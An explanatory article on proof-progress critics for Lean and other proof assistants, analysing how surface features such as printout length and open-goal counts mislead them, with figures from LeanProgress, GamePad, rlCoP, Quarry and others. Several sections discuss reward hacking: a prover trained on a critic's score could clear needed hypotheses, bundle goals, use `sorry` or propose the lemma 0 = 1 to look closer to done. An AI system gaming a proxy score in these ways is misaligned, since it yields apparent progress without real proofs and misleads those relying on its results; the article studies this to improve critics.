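# Surface features of tactic states that mislead proof-progress critics

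## What does a proof-progress critic read, and what does it predict?

A proof-progress critic is a machine-learning model that takes an unfinished formal proof as input and estimates how close it is to completion. Mathematicians write formal proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step, using a program called a proof assistant. Much recent work on critics uses the proof assistant Lean and Mathlib, its large library of definitions and theorems. Lean can confirm that a step is legal and list what remains to be proved, but it doesn't estimate how much work that will take. Mathematicians make this estimate from experience. An automated prover, which may try thousands of steps on one theorem, also needs an estimate, and critics are one attempt to provide it.

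People usually build a Lean proof with tactics, commands that each turn the current proof state into a new one. Once nothing remains to prove, Lean's kernel, a small trusted part of the system, checks the complete proof, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains.

### The state as text

Take a small theorem. Two real numbers x and y are non-negative and add up to 2; show that their product lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that whoever stated it also threw in the superfluous assumption that x is at most 7. Before the first tactic, Lean prints this:

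```
x y : ℝ
h₀ : 0 ≤ x
h₁ : 0 ≤ y
h₂ : x + y = 2
h₃ : x ≤ 7
⊢ 0 ≤ x * y ∧ x * y ≤ 1
```

The printout is the tactic state. It contains a single goal, which is a statement to prove together with everything available for proving it. The top line declares the variables, and the next four lines are hypotheses, each with a name and a statement. The proposition after the symbol ⊢ is the target (∧ means "and"). Many Lean users also call the target "the goal", but the textbook chapter *Using Lean as a Proof Assistant* calls this confusing and uses "goal" only for the target and hypotheses together, including the variables. That sense is more useful here because a critic reads the hypotheses as well as the target.

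Three tactics finish the proof. The tactic `constructor` splits the "and", which leaves two goals:

```
case left
x y : ℝ
h₀ : 0 ≤ x
h₁ : 0 ≤ y
h₂ : x + y = 2
h₃ : x ≤ 7
⊢ 0 ≤ x * y

case right
x y : ℝ
h₀ : 0 ≤ x
h₁ : 0 ≤ y
h₂ : x + y = 2
h₃ : x ≤ 7
⊢ x * y ≤ 1
```

Next, `exact mul_nonneg h₀ h₁` closes the left goal using the Mathlib lemma that a product of non-negative numbers is non-negative. The right goal follows from the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. Because a square is never negative, 4xy is at most (x + y)², which is 4. The arithmetic tactic `nlinarith` can complete this argument if given the hint that (x − y)² ≥ 0. Lean then reports that no goals remain. The proof does not use the hypothesis x ≤ 7.

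A critic built on a language model receives such a printout as a string of characters. According to the official Lean manual, the main goal comes first, some goals carry a case label, and each hypothesis appears with its name. The manual also documents that, by default, Lean hides most proofs inside expressions, cuts off terms nested beyond a set depth, and stops printing a term after 5,000 steps of its printing routine. Users can change all of these settings, so the same proof state can produce different text.

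*LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic of this sort, which reads only the text of the state. The paper's appendix happens to show the critic's output on two problems that Lean failed to interpret in full. The first is an algebra problem, (x − 9)/(x + 1) = 2. Its printed state contains many instances of `sorryAx`, a placeholder for expressions that Lean could not make sense of, and the conclusion itself is a placeholder. The critic predicts one remaining step. For the second problem, about greatest common divisors, it predicts ten. These are demonstrations of a user interface, not tests, so they are no evidence about accuracy, but they show that the critic outputs a number even when the state is badly damaged.

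### Steps, chances and rankings

The most literal measure of progress a critic can predict is the number of tactics still needed. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) connects this count to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does well. Here the tactic state is a position in a game, each tactic is a move, and the player is the policy, the model that proposes tactics. The policy loses one point per move until the proof is done. The value of a position is the total score the policy will collect from there, which is roughly −n if it needs n more moves.

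A step is one tactic, however much that tactic does. The example took three tactics, yet a single line can do the same job:

```
exact ⟨mul_nonneg h₀ h₁, by nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]⟩
```

"Three steps left" and "one step left" are both defensible labels for the same opening state. A remaining-steps label depends on the habits of the person or program that wrote the proof, as well as the difficulty of the theorem.

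Other critics output a chance of success. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) defines the value of a partial proof as the probability of eventually producing a valid proof from it. This value climbs to 1 along a successful proof and drops permanently at the first error Lean reports. The definition is an idealisation that motivates a reward scheme, not a description of a learned critic. In the search system *VERITAS* (2026), a critic gives each partial proof a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for the starting point, and the search discards states the critic rates as infeasible.

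A critic can also work without an absolute scale if it orders states correctly. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained an early Lean critic to pick which of two states was closer to a finished proof, and it ordered 78.0% of 6,510 test pairs correctly. *HunyuanProver* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) built one critic to predict the chance of success and another to predict the number of remaining steps by narrowing a coarse range to an exact figure. The value model in *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) learns from pairs, like the InternLM2.5-StepProver critic, but its input is a complete failed proof plus Lean's error messages rather than a bare tactic state, so findings about it apply only loosely to proof-progress critics.

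These numbers are mostly used to order a search. A typical prover keeps a list of the states it has reached, picks the most promising one, gets several tactics from the policy, runs them in Lean and adds the resulting states to the list. Without a critic, the prover usually ranks states by the probability the policy assigned to the tactics leading there. George and colleagues added their predicted step count to that ranking at a modest weight, and the share of Mathlib test theorems proved went from 41.4% to 45.2%.

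*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent critic used the same way. Its prover, Reaper-1, is a language model of 1.7 billion parameters with one output that writes tactics and another, the value head, that estimates how much work remains in the proof by sorting it into one of 32 bins. These estimates guide a tree search through the possible tactics. To measure the value head's contribution, Wang and colleagues replaced all its estimates with zero and reran the search on miniF2F, a benchmark with 244 competition-style test problems. In this test, the value head hardly changed the number of problems solved, which was 195 with it and 193 without. It made proofs slightly shorter, averaging 16.5 tactics instead of 17.4 on the 193 problems that both versions solved.

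The other use is as a training reward. Reinforcement learning for provers ordinarily rewards the policy when Lean accepts a finished proof, which may almost never happen on hard theorems. A critic's score could serve as a progress reward, given for partial progress towards a proof. George and colleagues suggest this only as future work. Reaper-1 does not quite do it either. Its policy learns from the tactics in proofs that Lean has verified, so the value head influences which proofs the search finds, but the policy gets no reward for reaching a highly rated state. A critic's misjudgements matter more when its score is the reward, because training then pushes the policy towards states that the critic overrates. During search, a misjudged state wastes some of the prover's time, but Lean still checks any proof it finds.

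### Where LeanProgress gets its labels

The labels for a remaining-steps critic have to come from proofs that people or programs have found, because no one can look up the true distance from a state to a proof. George and colleagues ran best-first search with ReProver, an existing tactic generator, on theorems from Mathlib and from Lean Workbook Plus, a large collection of formalised problems. They kept only the successful searches, and only the shortest proof when a search found several for one theorem.

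Each state along the chosen proof was then labeled with its number of remaining steps. If the search had found only the three-tactic proof of the example, the opening state would be labeled 3, the two-goal state 2, and the state with just the right-hand goal 1. If it had also found the one-line proof, the opening state would be labeled 1 and the two-goal state would not appear in the data.

This procedure yields mostly trivial proofs, averaging 2.47 steps, so a model trained on them could do well by always answering "one or two". George and colleagues therefore resampled the data, using a sampling ratio of 0.01 for proofs of one to five steps, raising it in stages for longer proofs, and using 1.0 for proofs of 21 steps or more. This raised the average length to 10.1 steps. They split the resampled data by theorem, so that no theorem contributed states to both the training and test sets, and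 fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a small language model for programming with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict the number of remaining steps.

They trained it in two versions. One received the tactic state alone, and the other also received the sequence of tactics applied so far. On 8,820 test states, the version with the state alone gave exactly the right number 62.5% of the time and was off by 5.08 steps on average. With the tactic history, exact matches rose to 75.8% and the mean error fell to 3.15 steps. The gap varies with the length of the proof:

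| Length of proof (steps) | Test states | Exact, state alone | Mean error, state alone | Exact, with history | Mean error, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 2,820 | 70.5% | 1.48 | 78.5% | 1.12 |
| 6–10 | 1,170 | 58.3% | 3.05 | 62.1% | 2.95 |
| 11–15 | 567 | 49.2% | 6.95 | 69.8% | 4.15 |
| 16–20 | 563 | 61.8% | 4.25 | 75.4% | 2.85 |
| 21 or more | 3,700 | 61.1% | 8.45 | 78.2% | 5.05 |
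| All | 8,820 | 62.5% | 5.08 | 75.8% | 3.15 |

Exact matches add nothing to the error, so the mean error of 5.08 steps without the history implies that the model missed the 37.5% of states it got wrong by about 13.5 steps on average. With the history, the average miss was about 13 steps. The history therefore made the critic right more often but left its misses about as large. A model that had learned something like distance would probably miss by one or two steps much of the time. Being either exactly right or far off looks more like recognising familiar proofs, but this is only a hint, because a small number of enormous misses could produce the same averages.

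George and colleagues think the history helps because it reveals the strategy under way, such as repeated use of logarithms. That is plausible, but the history also reveals how many tactics the prover has already used, which may be informative on its own. In either case, the text of the tactic state leaves out something that the critic could use.

Two features of the test set limit what the accuracy figures show about a critic's performance in a real search. Roughly 42% of the test states come from proofs of 21 steps or more, whereas the unadjusted data consist mostly of proofs of one or two steps, so a real search would give a critic a different mix of states. Every test state, like every training state, also comes from a successful proof.

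### Edits that keep the mathematics and edits that lose it

A surface feature is a property of the printed state that can change while the mathematics left to do stays the same. In the example, the hypotheses could have other names. The opening state prints as six lines and one goal, and after `constructor` it prints as fourteen lines and two goals, but proving those two goals proves the original. Surface features may still be good evidence of how hard a typical state is, since long printouts may well belong to harder theorems on the whole. But they can mislead about how hard a particular state is, and a prover can change many of them at will.

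The tactic `clear h₃` deletes the hypothesis x ≤ 7. This is a reversible edit, meaning that the old state can be recovered from the new one, so either is provable if the other is. Here one line recovers the hypothesis, since y ≥ 0 and x + y = 2 imply x ≤ 2. The printout is one line shorter, but the same three tactics still finish the proof, so the prover has used a step without making progress. Filters against repetition may miss this. Wang and colleagues' search discards a tactic if the resulting state prints identically to one already on the current path, but the state without h₃ prints differently, so it would pass as new.

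If we instead delete x + y = 2 with `clear h₂`, Lean reports no error. But x = 2 and y = 2 satisfy all the remaining hypotheses, and their product is 4, so the second half of the target is now false and the state has no proof. This is a lossy edit, meaning that it discards information and may leave the state harder to prove or, as here, unprovable. In proofs that succeed, the chance of success grows with each tactic that Lean accepts, but this does not hold in general, because Lean also accepts `clear h₂`, which reduces the chance to zero.

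Whether a lossy edit does damage depends on the target. After `constructor` splits the example, the left-hand goal is only 0 ≤ x·y, which follows from the two non-negativity hypotheses. Deleting x + y = 2 from that goal loses information the proof doesn't need. To distinguish this deletion from one that makes a goal unprovable, a critic has to relate the deleted hypothesis to what remains to be proved.

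No step count is correct for the opening state after `clear h₂`. LeanProgress was trained only on states from completed proofs, so its training data included no such state, but it still outputs a number of steps. `clear h₃` and `clear h₂` change its input text in much the same way, by removing one short line.

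## Why would a critic learn to judge a proof by how it looks?

Training adjusts a critic until its outputs match the labels, so the critic can learn to use any property of the text that helps predict them, whether or not that property is the reason the proof is nearly finished. Size is an obvious candidate. A finished proof has no goals left, so the states just before the end usually have only one or two. A state with five open goals needs at least five more tactics, unless one tactic closes several goals at once. Small states should therefore tend to come late in completed proofs, and a critic can do fairly well by using the length of the printed state.

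The printed tactic state tends to get shorter as a proof progresses, but not always. In the proof that x·y lies between 0 and 1, `constructor` more than doubles its length, so a critic that relied on length alone would score the first step as a setback.

Completed proofs also leave out the states that would correct this habit. George and colleagues trained their critic only on successful proofs, so it never saw a state that was short because something essential had been deleted. Shortness is therefore probably a more reliable sign of a nearly finished proof in the training data than among all the states a prover can reach.

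### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a critic is trained on ten states from two successful proofs. Each state has a single goal, and the critic's only input is the number of lines in the printout.

| Training state | Lines | Steps left | Half the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof A, start | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Proof A, after 1 step | 11 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Proof A, after 2 steps | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Proof A, after 3 steps | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
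| Proof A, after 4 steps | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Proof A, after 5 steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Proof B, start | 9 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Proof B, after 1 step | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Proof B, after 2 steps | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Proof B, after 3 steps | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Halving the number of lines gives an estimate that is off by 0.2 steps on average and never by more than half a step. If other successful proofs follow the same pattern, the rule will also do well on a test set of new theorems.

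Now take the eight-line state in proof A, which consists of a line of variables, six hypotheses and the target, and change its length directly:

| Change to the eight-line state | Lines | Steps left | Half the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Clear two hypotheses the proof doesn't use | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Clear one unused hypothesis and one essential one | 6 | No proof exists | 3 |
| Clear all six hypotheses | 2 | No proof exists | 1 |
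| Prove a useful intermediate fact and keep it as a hypothesis | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

Only the last change brings the proof closer to completion, and it is the only one that makes the estimate worse. The estimate improves most for the state with nothing left to work from. In the training proofs, the printout's length and the number of remaining steps fell together because mathematical work reduced both, but shortening the printout by other means leaves that work undone.

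A real critic reads the whole text, so it could learn to check whether the remaining hypotheses are enough to prove the goal. But these ten states don't require it to, because length tracks difficulty in all of them. A critic that counted lines would get almost the same training error as one that understood the mathematics, and counting lines is much easier to learn.

### How much does size predict on real proofs?

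*GamePad* (Huang et al., 2018) compared a classifier built on a few simple features with neural networks that read the full state. The data were 83,478 states from 1,602 lemmas in the formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups, in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq). The models classified each state as close to the end of the human-written proof (under about five steps), at a medium distance, or far away (about twenty steps or more). The data were split by lemma, so the test states came from proofs the models had not seen in training.

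The simple classifier, a support vector machine, received the size of the context (the hypotheses), the size of the target, the number of hypotheses, and an edit distance that presumably measures how closely some hypothesis resembles the target. One set of runs used Rocq's fully explicit terms, and the other left out implicit arguments, which a human reader rarely sees.

| Model | Accuracy, explicit terms | Accuracy, no implicit arguments |
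|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest class | 53.66% | 53.66% |
| Support vector machine on simple features | 57.37% | 57.52% |
| GRU (neural network) | 65.30% | 65.74% |
| TreeLSTM (neural network) | 68.44% | 66.30% |

The simple features improve on blind guessing by a little under 4 percentage points, while the networks improve on it by 12 to 15. On this data, then, a crude description of shape achieves only between a quarter and a third of the networks' gain. The rest of that gain need not come from mathematical understanding. The networks can also detect size, in finer detail than four numbers allow, and they learn a separate representation for each constant in the library, so they could learn which names tend to appear near the end of a proof.

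Leaving out implicit arguments cut the average context from about 4,000 nodes to 1,000 and barely changed the accuracies. But Huang and colleagues trained separate models on the shorter terms, so this result doesn't show that the models are insensitive to length. A trained model might react quite differently if its input suddenly shrank.

They also say that a good evaluator should assign a high number of remaining steps to states that lack the hypotheses needed for the target. Their data could teach this only in part, because in a finished human proof the author is about to supply any missing fact, so the number of remaining steps is always finite.

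Statistical studies of whole lemmas, with no critic involved, point in a similar direction. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues tested how well the size of a lemma's statement predicts the length of its proof, including the proofs of every lemma it depends on, in three large developments in the proof assistant Isabelle. They measured statement size by counting the distinct constants in the statement and in all the definitions behind it, which captures more than text length does. Even so, statement size explained only 35% to 49% of the variation in proof length.

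Ignoring constants whose definitions the proof never unfolds improved the fit. In JinjaThreads, a formalisation of a dialect of Java, the explained share rose from 35% to 71%. Like the hypothesis x ≤ 7, those constants lengthen the statement without adding to the work of proving it. But the correction requires the finished proof, which a critic doesn't have. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues argue that an engineer could approximate it by pruning obviously unrelated definitions in advance. They also concede that no predictor of this kind would work for Fermat's Last Theorem, which is short to state but took centuries to prove.

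The relation also varies a lot between projects. Proof length grows roughly with the square of statement size in about half of the archive's articles. Among the articles that fit this pattern best, Blanchette and colleagues found quadratic coefficients from 0.07 to 21.29, so a rule that works in one library could be badly wrong in another.

### Size as an explicit input

Some systems receive size features by design. *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues, 2018) introduced rlCoP, a prover for first-order logic. It grows a tree of inferences instead of using tactics, and its open goals are the branches it still has to close. Most of the inputs to its learned value predictor are chains of up to three symbols, which describe content. But the inputs also include the number of goals, the total size of all goals, the size and depth of the largest ones, and the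 two most common symbols with their frequencies.

Before any learning, rlCoP used a hand-written rule that gave a state with G open goals the value 0.95^G, on the reasoning that if the goals are independent, each additional one multiplies the chance of success by a constant factor. One open goal scores 0.95 and ten score about 0.60. On 2,003 problems, with a limit of 200,000 inferences per problem, the prover solved 770 using this rule and no learned policy. Replacing the rule with the learned value predictor raised this to 856 in the best of twenty training rounds and 815 in the last. With a learned policy as well, the prover solved 1,087 using the goal count and 1,235 using the learned value. So the predictor captured information beyond the goal count, but Kaliszyk and colleagues didn't test it without the size features, and it's unclear how much those features contributed.

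Unlike LeanProgress, rlCoP learned from failures too. It labelled states from unsuccessful searches 0 and states from successful ones near 1, with a slight reduction for each remaining inference. This should help, but naturally occurring failures may strengthen the association between size and failure. Kaliszyk and colleagues give the example of a prover that could finish in one step but instead keeps applying a rule that leads from P(0) to P(1), P(2) and so on, producing large failed states with ever longer terms. Small, tidy states that can't be proved would enter the data only if the search produced them, and rlCoP has no step like `clear`, which discards an assumption.

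Size features are still in use. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) describes an Isabelle prover whose learned reranker takes the number of remaining subgoals as an input. Some versions of the reranker also learn from a reward for reducing that number.

### Planning to Hammer

In *Planning to Hammer*, Zhang, Di and colleagues (2026) built a difficulty model entirely from counts, lengths and simple yes-or-no features, and measured how much it helped their system, Quarry, which uses Rocq to prove theorems about programs. A language model (GPT-5.2 in the main experiments) proposes lemmas and writes a short proof of the theorem that relies on them. Rocq checks that this proof works if the lemmas are assumed. CoqHammer, which passes goals to external automatic provers, then tries to prove each lemma. If it fails on a lemma, Quarry breaks that lemma down in the same way.

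The language model proposes up to eight such plans at a time, and by default Quarry commits to one. Running CoqHammer on every lemma of every plan would be too slow, at up to 30 seconds per lemma from a budget of ten minutes per theorem. So the difficulty model scores the lemmas, each plan receives the score of its hardest lemma, and Quarry picks the plan with the lowest score. This is not quite a proof-progress critic, because it scores the opening state of a lemma and doesn't estimate a number of steps. It is a close relative, though, with the advantage that all 28 of its inputs are public:

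| Where the features come from | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| State after `repeat intro`: goals | 1 | Number of open goals |
| State after `repeat intro`: targets | 9 | Characters and tokens in the target; total and maximum length over all goals; remaining "for all" quantifiers, implications, connectives and comparisons; whether the target is False or a negation |
| State after `repeat intro`: hypotheses | 9 | Number of hypotheses; their total, average and maximum length; total and maximum tokens; connectives; certain programming keywords; names of map and set operations |
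| Raw statement of the lemma | 9 | Characters and tokens; both kinds of quantifier, implications, connectives, comparisons and programming keywords; whether it contains an equality or inequality sign |

The model multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues trained the weights on 200 goals from projects outside their benchmarks, using pairs of plans for the same goal, one that succeeded and one that failed. Target size and context size both got large positive weights, so clearing a hypothesis will generally make a lemma look easier, even if the proof needs that hypothesis.

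Zhang and colleagues call using the raw statement alone brittle, because statements that look alike can differ greatly in difficulty depending on what their definitions unfold to. They instead run `repeat intro` first, which moves the outermost quantified variables and assumptions into the context. For example, "for all n, if n > 2 then P(n)" starts as one long target with no hypotheses. Afterwards, n and the assumption n > 2 are in the context, and the target is just P(n). The mathematical content is the same, but the features now describe the state that CoqHammer will receive, and they depend less on whether whoever wrote the lemma put an assumption in the target or the context.

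This doesn't deal with the original problem, because `repeat intro` leaves most definitions folded, and the paper acknowledges that the ranker can miss difficulty hidden behind one. The paper also describes the new features as robust to variable names and quantifier order, but it doesn't test this. For names it can't be strictly true, since several features are lengths in characters, and renaming `n` to `vertex_count` changes them.

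They evaluated the features on 100 theorems from assorted Rocq projects (CoqGym100), 100 from a graph-theory verification project (Wigderson100) and 58 translated from verified Rust programs (TransBench58). The last column converts the percentages into theorems:

| Ranking of plans | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 | TransBench58 | Proved, of 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 49% | 12% | 107 |
| 9 statement features | 49% | 51% | 9% | 105 |
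| 19 features after `repeat intro` | 54% | 50% | 14% | 112 |
| All 28 features | 55% | 52% | 16% | 116 |

Ranking by all 28 features led to nine more proved theorems than no ranking, while ranking by the raw statement led to no gain. These differences are small. The comparison between feature sets reuses the same recorded plans, which removes the randomness of the language model, but a difference of two theorems could still be chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the statement features' poor results to the gap between training and test projects. That explanation only partly fits the results, because the statement features did worse than no ranking on CoqGym100, which comes from the same corpus as the training goals, and better on Wigderson100, which doesn't.

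Ranking plans by their lemmas' average score gave 50%, 49% and 10%, about the same as no ranking or slightly worse, probably because a few easy lemmas can keep the average high even when another is impossible.

Longer lemmas don't always score as harder in this model. In the paper's main example, the lemma that a graph's maximum degree is at least the degree of any vertex has only one assumption but scores 0.51, the hardest of four. A visibly longer lemma with three assumptions scores 0.38, so some combination of the other features must outweigh length here.

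### When is a predictive feature fair evidence?

There is a good case for using features like these. GPT-5.2 gets no reward for writing lemmas with low difficulty scores, so when it writes a short lemma, it does so for ordinary reasons. Quarry can choose between plans by score as long as low-scoring plans succeed more often than high-scoring ones, whether or not shortness causes the success. The same is true of a search that ranks states nobody has edited to influence the critic. The features also take very little compute, and a wrong guess only wastes time.

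A reduction in size is sometimes part of the progress itself, as when proving a goal removes it from the list. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), which concerns people who adapt to automated decisions, distinguishes improvement, where someone changes a feature that affects the real outcome, from gaming, where the feature has no such effect. In a proof, changes to the same feature can be either kind. Rewriting a complicated expression into a simple one shortens the state, and so does `clear h₂`. Features therefore can't be sorted in advance into reliable and misleading ones, because the distinction depends on which tactic changed them.

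The defence weakens once a policy learns from the critic's scores, because training then changes which states the critic evaluates. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions of some base policy. In its definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy had. Even a real correlation under the base policy may not hold for a policy that behaves differently.

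If Quarry's language model were trained to produce plans with low difficulty scores, it could propose the single lemma 0 = 1. Rocq would accept the plan provisionally, since anything follows from a false statement. The lemma has five characters and no hypotheses, so judged by size it is about as easy as a lemma can get. Zhang and colleagues don't report this happening, and their language model had no incentive to do this.

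Picking the lowest-scoring of eight plans is already a mild form of optimisation, and it seems to be harmless. Quarry proved 77 theorems with one plan per goal and 116 with eight, and the gains levelled off after about twelve plans, with no reported decline. But most of that increase doesn't depend on the scores, since Quarry proved 107 theorems with eight unranked plans.

Some evidence from theorem proving suggests that a learned value predictor is tuned to the policy it was trained with. Kaliszyk and colleagues' final system solved 1,235 problems. When they replaced its value predictor with the best one from the runs that had no learned policy, it solved 1,144. The older predictor still did better than counting goals, and part of the drop may reflect poorer training data from a weaker prover. The policy also wasn't trained to raise the predictor's score, so this comparison measures only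 the effect of unfamiliar states.

Deliberately optimising for a critic's score also favours states that the critic overrates. Tien, He and colleagues (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022) studied reward models trained on preferences, outside theorem proving, and found that irrelevant input features made the models more likely to learn the wrong reward. Optimising such a reward generally drove the policy away from the training data, towards behaviour with a high predicted reward but a low true one.

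The usual remedy, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also describes, is to keep the new policy close to the base policy, especially when the proxy is only weakly correlated with the true reward. But a prover that can't yet prove hard theorems has to reach states it doesn't reach now, and staying close to the base policy makes that harder. Nobody has checked whether, in those new states, a short tactic state still means the proof is nearly done.

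## Do fewer open goals mean the proof is closer?

The number of open goals is probably the easiest surface feature to compute. In the running example, the proof that x·y lies between 0 and 1, the first useful step is `constructor`, which raises the count from one to two. rlCoP's goal-counting rule would therefore lower the score from 0.95 to about 0.90.

| State | Open goals | Tactics left in total | Tactics left on the longest branch |
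|---|---|---|---|
| Opening state | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After `constructor` | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| After proving the left-hand goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After proving the right-hand goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column treats the two goals as separate branches and counts only the longer one. The total number of tactics left falls by one at every step, while the number of open goals rises and then falls. The opening state and the state with only the right-hand goal each have one open goal, but the first is three tactics from the end and the second is one.

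Proof steps other than splitting a conjunction can also increase the number of open goals. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (Rajaee, Pratik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of induction, which replaces one statement with a base case and an inductive step.

A falling goal count is better evidence than a rising one. When a tactic closes a goal without changing the others, that part of the proof is done. But the remaining goals may still be unprovable. If the prover deletes x + y = 2 with `clear h₂` and then runs `constructor`, it can still prove 0 ≤ x·y in one step. The count drops from two to one, but the remaining goal has no proof.

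### Lowering the count without proving anything

The simplest way for a prover to keep the goal count low is to leave goals unsplit. In the running example, it can keep rewriting expressions in both halves of the conjunction while the count stays at one. It can also combine new goals. If a proof needs two intermediate facts A and B, the prover has to prove both whether it states them separately, which adds two goals, or as the single fact "A and B", which adds one.

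Many goals combine several claims without looking like conjunctions. An "if and only if" statement is one goal until `constructor` splits it into two implications, and an equality between two sets is one goal until the prover splits it into two inclusions. The number of open goals therefore depends partly on how far the prover has unpacked the statement.

Focusing hides goals instead of joining them. In Lean, a bullet restricts a block of tactics to one goal, and Lean prints only that goal inside the block. In the running example, focusing after `constructor` halves the printout, and the other goal comes back when the block ends. Search programs do something similar. *Nazrin* (2026) describes a search in which some nodes hold a collection of goals and others hold a single goal that the prover has selected from it. Moving from the collection to the single goal proves nothing, so a critic's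 score for the single goal gives little information about the whole proof unless the program also tracks the other goals.

A cruder way to lower the count is to use the Lean keyword `sorry`, which closes any goal with a placeholder for a missing proof. A program that only counted goals would treat this as progress, so it needs a separate check. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, rejects any tactic that leaves a `sorry` in the proof (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

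AlphaProof uses a private version of the placeholder to separate goals. When a tactic splits "P and Q", the system makes two copies of the state. It fills in Q with the placeholder in one copy, leaving P open, and does the reverse in the other. Each copy has one open goal, but the search records that it must prove both, and Lean checks the finished proof without the placeholders.

### One score for several goals

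A critic can read the whole printed state and return one number, as LeanProgress does. This fits how Isabelle and Lean work. According to *Abduction Prover in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), both keep their open goals in a form closer to one joint state than to a tree of separate problems, and a tree makes it harder to track what remains to be proved after several tactics. When a critic reads the whole state, its input includes the number of open goals, and it can learn to rely on that number.

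The alternative is to score each goal separately and combine the scores. *LeanTree* (2025) argues that this makes the critic's task easier, because a state is a list of goals that can grow without limit during a search. Scoring goals separately also keeps the number of open goals out of the critic's input.

Scoring goals separately only makes sense if they are independent, and some aren't. Suppose the theorem is that some whole number n satisfies 3 < n and n < 4. A prover can postpone choosing n, which leaves the goals 3 < ?n and ?n < 4, where ?n is a metavariable, a placeholder that the prover will fill in later. Each goal is trivial alone, since 10 works for the first and 0 for the second, but no whole number satisfies both. A critic that scored the goals separately could give each a 0.99 chance of being proved and multiply these to get 0.98 for the pair, when the correct value is 0.

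Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, deal with this by checking for dependencies and splitting a state only where its goals don't share a metavariable. They contrast their method with GPT-f, an earlier prover that takes the entire tactic state as input. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a Lean prover from the company Harmonic with a stricter rule, which keeps all the new goals in one state if any of them contains a metavariable. AlphaProof splits a state when its goals are independent. Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues (2024), in *QEDCartographer*, built a critic for Rocq that scores each goal by itself, treating the goals as problems the prover can solve individually.

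These systems combine the scores in different ways. Lample and colleagues' critic estimates the chance of proving a goal, and the search multiplies the chances of all the goals that a tactic creates. Multiplying assumes that success on one goal is independent of success on another, an assumption Lample and colleagues say they make for simplicity. The critic seems useful, since removing it lowered the share of test theorems proved from 57.4% to 52.2% in Metamath, a much more basic proof system than Lean. That comparison only tested removing the critic, so it doesn't show whether multiplying is the best way to combine its scores.

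QEDCartographer also multiplies scores, but each score encodes a number of steps. In the paper's example, a goal that needs n more steps has the value 0.9^n. After an induction, the base case needs one step and has the value 0.9, and the inductive step needs five and has the value 0.59. Their product is 0.531, or 0.9^6, so multiplying the values is equivalent to adding the steps. *LEVER* (2026) adds scores directly, and lower scores are better. A decomposition's score is the sum of its subgoals' scores, and a goal's score is the lowest among its available proofs.

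AlphaProof's value for a state with several goals is minus the number of tactics in the longest branch of the proof. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the tactics in all the branches would be more natural, but they chose this rule because it encourages the prover to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. AlphaProof's search also works first on the goal that looks hardest, as does Aristotle's.

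Trying the hardest goal first makes sense because one impossible goal makes the whole attempt fail. But if the critic rates an impossible goal as easy, the search will leave it until last and may waste time proving the others. Aristotle partly protects against this by also trying to prove the negation of each individual goal, which could let it reject x·y ≤ 1 after `clear h₂`.

### What bundling does to the score

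Suppose a critic predicts that each of two goals needs four more steps, and that the single goal joining them with "and" needs six. Suppose a second critic predicts a 0.8 chance of success for each separate goal and 0.75 for the joined goal.

| Rule for combining scores | Two separate goals | One bundled goal | Apparent effect of bundling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the predicted steps | 8 | 6 | Gain of 2 steps |
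| Take the longest branch | 4 | 6 | Loss of 2 steps |
| Multiply the chances | 0.64 | 0.75 | Gain of 0.11 |
| Take the lowest chance | 0.80 | 0.75 | Loss of 0.05 |

Bundling proves nothing, yet it looks like progress under two of the rules. The obvious proof of the bundled goal splits it and then proves both halves, which takes nine steps in total, or five along the longest branch. A consistent critic would show bundling as a loss of one step, whether it counted all the steps or only those on the longest branch. In this example, the longest-branch rule at least correctly shows a loss.

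The prediction of six steps could still be correct if three of the four steps for each goal are the same rewrites. The prover could then apply these to the whole conjunction, split it, and finish each half in one step, for a total of six. Bundling would save two tactics, but only because one tactic can rewrite both halves at once, and the mathematics left to do would be the same.

Multiplying the chances of proving each goal can underestimate the chance of proving them all. Two halves of a theorem often depend on the same hypotheses and lemmas, so a prover that can prove one is more likely to prove the other. If each has a 0.8 chance, the chance of proving both could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8. The bundled score of 0.75 may therefore be more accurate than the product of 0.64. The rise from 0.64 to 0.75 still isn't progress, because it comes from comparing a direct estimate with one that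 assumes independence.

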